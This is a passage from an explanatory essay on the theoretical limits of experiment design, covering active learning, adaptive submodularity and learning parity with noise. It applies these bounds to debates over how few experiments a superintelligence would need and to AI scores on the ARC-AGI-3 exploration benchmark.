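Price and Zhou outline a similar argument and credit the guarantee to Dasgupta, who published it in 2004. When the hypotheses have unequal probabilities, the factor for the average number of tests is of order $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest of those probabilities.

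Price and Zhou also prove that, for some constant $c>0$, it is NP-hard to always stay within a factor $c\log|H|$ of the fewest queries. In the machine example, the difficulty comes from confirming that the machine works, which requires tests that together cover every part. Choosing the fewest such tests is a set cover problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate well. Price and Zhou believe their result is new, although Nogueira and Laber had already studied the hardness of minimizing the worst-case number of tests in *On the hardness of the minimum height decision tree problem* (2004).

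### Tests with diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the diminishing returns of submodular functions to tests whose outcomes the experimenter doesn't know in advance. Let $f$ assign a value to the outcomes so far, $\psi$, and let $\Delta(e\,|\,\psi)$ be the expected increase in value from running test $e$ next. The function is adaptive submodular if

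$$\Delta(e\,|\,\psi)\ge\Delta(e\,|\,\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the outcomes in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, no test becomes more useful because the experimenter ran others first.

The total probability of the hypotheses ruled out so far has this property. Suppose the remaining hypotheses that predict a test result of 0 have total probability $a_0$, and those that predict 1 have total probability $a_1$. On average, the test rules out hypotheses with total probability $2a_0a_1/(a_0+a_1)$, which can't rise as $a_0$ and $a_1$ shrink.

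If more outcomes also never lower the value, the greedy method has two guarantees. With a fixed number of tests, it achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best adaptive strategy. If the goal is instead to reach a value $Q$, *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proved that the expected cost is at most $4(1+\ln(Q/\eta))$ times the minimum, where $\eta$ is the smallest amount by which a strategy can fall short of $Q$. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can improve on this second guarantee by more than a constant factor. With equally likely hypotheses, $Q/\eta$ is $|H|-1$, so the guaranteed factor is again of order $\log|H|$.

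Golovin and Krause originally claimed a factor of $1+\ln(Q/\eta)$. Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof in 2017, and Golovin and Krause replaced the factor with its square. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, disproved both versions with an example that has four tests. The goal is to get one positive result. Four hidden switches are each off with probability 0.72. The first test is positive if switch 1 or 2 is on, the second if 3 or 4 is on, and the third if 1 or 3 is on. Each of these costs 1, while the fourth test costs 3.6 and is always positive. The best order is the first test, then the second, then the fourth, which costs 2.50 on average. The greedy method can start with the third test, which is as likely to be positive as the first two, but if it is negative, switches 2 and 4 have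 to be checked separately. This order costs 2.88 on average, or 15% more, although both claims implied that the greedy method would be optimal here.

Diminishing returns also make each step faster to compute. A test's gain cannot have risen since the program last computed it, so the program can skip any test whose old gain is below the best new one. In Golovin and Krause's experiments, this cut the number of evaluations by a factor of about 3.5 to 7 for 46 temperature sensors and 30 to 38 for 357 traffic sensors.

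### Why information gain can mislead

Information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a test that singles out one of them yields 0.54 bits. If other tests leave only that hypothesis and one rival, the same test yields 1 bit. This isn't a problem when yes-or-no tests have no noise and the experimenter wants to know exactly which hypothesis is true, because the test with the highest information gain then also splits the probability most evenly.

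To handle noise, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) replaces each hypothesis with several noisy copies, such as one for each test that might give a false outcome. The experimenter needs to know which hypothesis is true, but not which of its copies. Splitting the copies evenly is then a poor strategy, because a test that returns a fair coin toss splits them exactly in half but gives no information about the system.

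An experimenter can instead choose each test to maximize the expected information about the answer they want, but this can also take far more tests than necessary, even without noise. Suppose a machine has 1,024 gauges, of which only one works, and that gauge shows whether the machine is faulty. Ten other tests each reveal one binary digit of the working gauge's position. A digit alone gives no information about whether the machine is faulty, while checking a gauge at random gives 1/1,024 of a bit on average. This experimenter therefore checks the gauges one by one, which takes about 512 tests on average, whereas reading the ten digits and then checking the working gauge takes 11.

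Equivalence class edge cutting, or EC², avoids both mistakes. The method links every pair of hypotheses that imply different answers and weights each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities (*Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, 2021). An outcome cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The experimenter runs the test that cuts the most weight on average. In the example, reading the first digit cuts 75% of the weight and checking a gauge cuts about 0.3%, so the experimenter starts with the digits.

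EC² is nearly optimal for tests without noise. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that noise may leave some links uncut even after every test, so the experimenter has to accept some chance of error. Noise also increases the computation, because each hypothesis needs a copy for every possible combination of false outcomes. If any of 30 outcomes may be false, each hypothesis has about a billion copies.

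### When no hypothesis fits perfectly

In agnostic learning, one misleading label makes the greedy method permanently eliminate the best hypothesis. The method's queries are also predictable, so misleading labels may fall on exactly the points it queries. Price and Zhou's algorithm avoids both problems. It gives every hypothesis a weight and multiplies that weight by about 0.82 for each wrong prediction, instead of setting it to zero. It also picks each query at random from many informative points, so a few misleading labels do little damage. As a result, it uses a number of labels within a factor of order $\log|H|$ of the minimum when a constant multiple of the lowest possible error is acceptable.

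The best hypothesis can still lose weight at first. Suppose two other hypotheses hold almost all the weight. The most informative points seem to be those where these two disagree, and the heavier one may be right at all of them while the best hypothesis is wrong at a few. To keep the algorithm from getting stuck, Price and Zhou halve the weight of any dominant cluster of similar hypotheses when they choose queries. This directs some queries to points where the cluster disagrees with the rest.

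Price and Zhou's algorithm can need exponentially fewer labels than older methods, which query any point where the remaining hypotheses disagree. In one of their examples, scaled to a million hypotheses, the labels of 20 points give the true hypothesis's number in binary, but those points are mixed with a million much less informative ones. The hypotheses disagree about every point, so the older methods choose almost at random and need about 50,000 queries to find one of the 20, while Price and Zhou's algorithm queries the 20 from the start.

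To plan the experiments, the algorithm has to evaluate every hypothesis at every point. Its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, but that number can be enormous. For example, 100 switches allow more than $10^{30}$ conjunctions. Price and Zhou suggest that a class with more structure might not require this exhaustive evaluation.

*Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) extended the approach to logistic regression, an infinite class in which each hypothesis gives the probability of label 1 as a smooth function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the best method needs $m$ labels for an error of $\epsilon/2$, their algorithm reaches an error of $17\epsilon$ with probability at least 0.7, and the number of labels it uses is $d^2$ times a polynomial in $m$, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is looser than a factor of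 $\log|H|$, and it assumes that some hypothesis in the class is exactly right, but it still preserves exponential savings over passive learning. In one example with $N$ points in a row, passive learning needs order $N$ labels, while their algorithm needs a power of $\log N$.

The algorithm queries each chosen point twice. Suppose that, at one such point, half the weight is on a hypothesis that always predicts 1 and half on one that always predicts 0, while the true probability of a 1 is 1/2. A single label doesn't raise the weight of the true hypothesis, because the average prediction was already 1/2. Two labels differ half the time, which rules out both wrong hypotheses.

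### Planning with a hidden state

Planning is even harder when experiments change a system whose state the experimenter can't see. Theorists model this case as a partially observable Markov decision process. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether a plan can reach a given expected reward over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if the experimenter knows every probability in the system. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably many harder ones.

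A plan for such a system must specify an action for every sequence of outcomes. With two possible outcomes per step, there are more than $10^{15}$ sequences after 50 steps, so the best plan may be too long to write down. If the experimenter can see the state, the best action depends only on the state and the number of steps left, and a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

Identifying a fixed hypothesis is the special case of a partially observed problem in which the hidden state never changes. Golovin and Krause therefore see adaptive submodularity as a way to widen the range of such problems that a fast method can solve nearly optimally. They note that people typically use heuristics for the general problem, without guarantees of near-optimality.

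### Enough data but no fast way to use them

Even when choosing experiments is easy, working out what the outcomes imply can be hard. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Suppose an unknown group of switches, out of 1,000, controls a light. The light is on if an odd number of switches in the group are on, and off otherwise. The experimenter sees whether the light is on for random settings of all the switches.

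If every outcome is correct, slightly more than 1,000 examples are enough, and a computer can quickly find the group by solving a system of linear equations. If each outcome is wrong with probability 0.1, about 2,000 examples still contain enough information, because every wrong group predicts about half of the outcomes incorrectly and the right one only about a tenth. But there are $2^{1000}$ groups to check. The experimenter could instead keep picking 1,000 examples and solving the equations until all the outcomes picked were correct, but this would take about $6\times10^{45}$ attempts on average. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method, which takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time for $n$ switches, but nobody knows a polynomial-time one.

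An experimenter who can set the switches can avoid the problem by turning on one switch at a time, repeating each test 15 times and taking the majority outcome. This method needs 15,000 tests, about 7.5 times the information-theoretic minimum, but hardly any computation. If the errors are independent, it identifies the whole group with probability above 95%.

### Typical problems

NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness describe the hardest cases of a problem, and many other cases are easy. Finding a threshold, for example, takes almost no planning. Al-Thani and colleagues report that the greedy method performed very well on real-world identification problems. They compared it with lower bounds from Huffman coding, which gives the lowest average number of experiments when the experimenter can test any group of hypotheses.

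An experimenter can also calculate a limit on how much a better plan could help in their own case. If $f$ is adaptive submodular, no plan for the next $k$ tests can add more expected value than the sum of the $k$ largest current gains. In Golovin and Krause's sensor experiments, this limit was tighter than the general 63% guarantee.

Parity with noise appears to be hard even in typical cases. Given examples for any secret group, the experimenter can pick a second group at random and flip each outcome for which an odd number of the second group's switches are on. This produces examples for a new, random secret group, and anyone who finds that group can easily recover the original. A fast method that worked for most groups could therefore be used to solve all of them. Cryptographers have built encryption and authentication schemes on the assumption that no such method exists. Nobody has proved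 this assumption, even assuming that P ≠ NP.

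## What the bounds imply for a superintelligent experimenter

Some people expect that a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at every kind of thinking, would need very few experiments to learn how the world works. In a well-known argument, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons that the laws that matter are short to state, that observations carry an enormous number of bits, and that people extract only a tiny fraction of them. He concludes that a mind that used its data well could identify the laws from very little of it.

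Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story in which flickering stars transmit a message at one bit per second. After seven weeks humanity has about 4 million bits, which form a picture of another universe. Two more pictures arrive over the next twenty years, after which physicists barely need to change their theory of that universe. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal quotes the story's boldest claim, that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

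Yudkowsky also argues from Einstein's confidence in general relativity before astronomers had checked its new predictions. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out the right equations, or he would almost certainly have thought of wrong ones. It would be a coincidence if he had exactly enough, so he probably had much more than he needed. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because physicists don't propose millions of wrong theories for every right one.

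In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list ways to replace tests with thought. An AI could find the answer in old data, think of a faster test, run many unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one whose results are hard to untangle. It could also skip the test and build a device that would work if any of its ten best guesses were right. They concede that the need for data may limit how quickly an AI can act, but expect this limit to be much weaker than it seems.

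### Short laws and rich data

A law with a short description can take few tests to identify, but it doesn't always. Fewer than $2^{101}$ rules can be described in 100 bits or less, so the counting bound allows the right one to be found in 101 yes-or-no tests. But a rule that gives "yes" for a single input and "no" for all others can also have a short description, and finding that input can take a huge number of tests.

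An experimenter also rarely lacks the general laws, since an AI can look up general relativity. titotal points out that the shape of a blade of grass depends on its density, its mass and the structures inside its cells, none of which a webcam can show. Many of the unknowns in medicine and engineering are likewise properties of a particular system, and there can be a huge number of them even when the laws are short.

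Under the second premise, every bit in an observation is information about the question. A colour webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 7.4 million bits, but once twenty frames have shown an apple falling with constant acceleration, the twenty-first is almost entirely predictable, so it adds little information. Some rival hypotheses also predict the same frames. As titotal notes, the apple would look the same if nothing attracted it and the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. The KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions is practically zero, so more frames wouldn't help tell them apart.

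Newton's theory also implies that two apples attract each other. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart, this pull narrows the gap by less than three billionths of a metre in ten seconds. If a camera measures the gap to within 0.1 millimetres, the bound for two close hypotheses implies that detecting the pull would take about 7 billion ten-second recordings, even without wind. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s using balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. His apparatus made the signal larger and the noise smaller, which no analysis of apple videos could do.

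A weaker reading of Yudkowsky's claim is only that general relativity is somewhere on the superintelligence's list of hypotheses. titotal acknowledges this reading but argues against the stronger one, in which the frames make the theory likely. The superintelligence needs data to eliminate the other hypotheses, but it can list general relativity without any, so the bounds don't rule out the weaker claim.

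As for the third premise, Einstein extracted a great deal from existing data, but he had a lot of data to start with. His equations follow, apart from one constant, from four assumptions: the laws have the same form in all coordinates, energy is conserved, gravity depends only on the curvature of space and time in a simple way, and Newton's law holds in everyday conditions. Most of the 27 bits went into choosing those assumptions, and that choice drew on centuries of experiments. Einstein could also check his theory against Mercury, whose orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this only because they had measured the planet's position precisely for generations.

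Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Mercury's orbit had already confirmed general relativity, and that scientists discounted this evidence only because it was older than the theory. They are right that the order doesn't matter in principle, because the odds depend only on what each theory predicts. But someone who tries a million theories on old data will probably find one that fits well by luck, so that theory needs about 20 more bits of evidence than one chosen in advance.

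How many tests a better mind could save also depends on how far people are from the bound. Suppose there are a billion hypotheses and each test people choose rules out a quarter of those left. People then need 73 tests, 2.4 times as many as the 30 needed by a perfect experimenter who always rules out half. The saving can be exponential only where people's tests rule out almost nothing and much better tests exist.

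### What a better mind can change

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to speed up science greatly, but he asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also describes particle physics as limited more by instruments than by thought, although he allows that smarter scientists might learn more from existing data. The disagreement is therefore largely about which terms in the bounds a better mind can change.

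A superintelligent experimenter can shrink the hypothesis class by noticing that old data already exclude most candidates. The bounds don't limit how far this can go, because they all take the class as given. Excluding half of the candidates in advance saves only one test if each test splits them evenly, but it saves half of the tests if each can rule out only one candidate. If the experimenter excludes the truth by mistake, the class is misspecified, and well-chosen tests may never reveal the error.

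Suppose that after all this thinking, the experimenter still lacks 1,000 bits. If each test gives a yes or a no, it needs at least 1,000 tests, however intelligent it is. One measurement could in principle supply all 1,000 bits, but if the result is a single number with Gaussian noise, the signal power would have to be about $10^{602}$ times the noise power. An instrument that takes 1,000 separate readings at once needs a signal-to-noise ratio of only 3 for each reading, since $\tfrac12\log_2(1+3)=1$. The readings must also depend on different unknowns, because readings of the same unknown would mostly repeat each other.

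A better mind might be very good at designing such measurements. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

Noise is harder to think away. Take a drug trial in which 10% of untreated patients and 9% of treated patients have a heart attack. With $n$ patients in each group, the difference between the observed rates has variance $(0.10\times0.90+0.09\times0.91)/n=0.1719/n$. Trials usually allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This requires the true difference to be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors, so

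$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times0.1719}{0.01^2}\approx13{,}500.$$

A superintelligence that saw only which patients had a heart attack would need about as many patients as human researchers would. It could stop early when the results were clear, but this would reduce the average number of patients only by a constant factor.

A superintelligent experimenter could do much better by measuring patients' risk more precisely. If it could pick out people with a 40% risk, and the drug still prevented one heart attack in ten, about 2,300 patients per group would be enough, instead of 13,500. In the extreme case, if a test showed with certainty who would have a heart attack without the drug, the trial would need no untreated group. With 16 such patients, there is an 81% chance that at least one avoids a heart attack, and a single case would prove that the drug can work. The larger number is therefore due partly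 to ignorance about the patients, which a better mind could reduce, and partly to whatever chance remains when everything measurable is known. The bounds don't show how much each contributes. Amodei expects that in chaotic systems even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.

A superintelligence may design the ideal intervention, but carrying it out in the physical world also takes equipment, money and permission. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that AIs can learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. A simulation works out the consequences of what its designers already know or assume, so it can replace a physical test if its model is accurate, but it can't reveal an effect that the model leaves out.

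Faster thought doesn't shorten the wait for each round of results either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 1.2 hours, because the other hour doesn't change. Running more tests at once has limits too. In a search along a line, going from one test per round to 999 reduces the number of rounds only tenfold. In problems with hidden layers, adding tests to each round may hardly help.

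The experimenter could instead try to shorten the rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering one bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs, so that a laboratory doesn't have to synthesize each one. Amodei thinks cells and animals may set a minimum time that no intelligence can reduce, but he adds that many discoveries in biology are independent and can proceed in parallel. A commenter in an online discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks.

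Yudkowsky offers some evidence about which fields' progress is limited by thinking. Most laboratories close overnight so researchers can sleep, which suggests the researchers limit progress more than the equipment does. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time.

More computation would help an experimenter approach the bounds but not beat them, because the bounds hold even with unlimited computation. For a million hypotheses that 20 tests can separate, perfect planning would reduce the worst-case number of tests under greedy selection by at most a factor of 14. Some calculations would also remain infeasible, such as storing the full quantum state of 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction. Each electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so the state has $10^{84}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.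 Physicists use approximations instead, and they need experiments to find out how accurate these are.

An experimenter also doesn't need to know which of its ten best guesses is right if it can build a device that works under all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites that engineers equipped with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This approach is practical when few hypotheses remain and one design can cover them all.

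### Misreading worst cases and best cases

A worst-case bound describes the hardest systems its assumptions allow, so a particular system may need far fewer tests. Finding the best combination of ten settings can take 9.8 million tests if a peak may be hidden anywhere, but only 51 if the function is convex and each test also reveals the slope. To conclude that a superintelligence would need millions of tests to tune a chemical process, we would need evidence that the process is one of the hard cases and that the superintelligence knows no more about it than the bound assumes.

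An experimenter may need far more tests than the counting bound. Gaining Yudkowsky's 27 bits would take only 27 tests if each test ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses and never gave a wrong answer. It would take about 3,700 tests if 45% of the answers were wrong, and about 50 million on average if each test could check only one hypothesis.

Yudkowsky warns that a limit can exist and still lie far beyond anything people have achieved. He is right, but whether this holds for a particular problem depends on which tests are available and how reliable they are, as well as on the number of hypotheses.

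### How efficiently current systems explore

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently an AI explores an unknown system. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells each turn and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers checked that random moves don't solve any level after the first, even in a million steps.

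The benchmark counts only moves that affect the game as actions, not reasoning or tool use, so it measures something close to query complexity. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for learning such games, explains that extra actions are penalized quadratically and that later levels count for more. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to solve a level therefore gets only a quarter of the credit. Because exploring uses actions, it can lower the score sharply, and *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) studies the trade-off between exploring a game and solving it.

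AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly in 2026. People could solve every game, but in March the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

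The two setups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning. That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

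The bounds assume that an experimenter remembers every outcome. One that forgets has to repeat experiments, so better memory can reduce the number of actions a model takes even if it is no better at choosing them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found a large effect of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action.

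Comparisons between models are therefore fair only within one harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports the 99.9% and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Some news coverage compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, but the two came from different setups. In the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for another harness, in which Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The 99.95% comes from the harness's developers, not ARC Prize.

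These results show that an AI can now explore some unfamiliar systems with fewer actions than a typical person. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules, which amounts to using a small hypothesis class. The games suit this approach because their designers used only basic ideas such as objects, simple geometry and intuitive physics, and people can solve most of them within minutes. The player also sees the result of each action at once, unlike an experimenter who must wait for cells to grow. The score compares AI systems with people, not with the fewest actions any method would need, so it doesn't show how close Astra is to a lower bound.

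Astra also used what it had learned from its training data in each game. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems still need much more data than people to learn a new skill through training, although they learn far more efficiently from information they receive while working on a task. Forethought expects AI research to close this gap eventually. For now, a model learns a concept such as the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and code examples, and could not learn it from the original paper alone.
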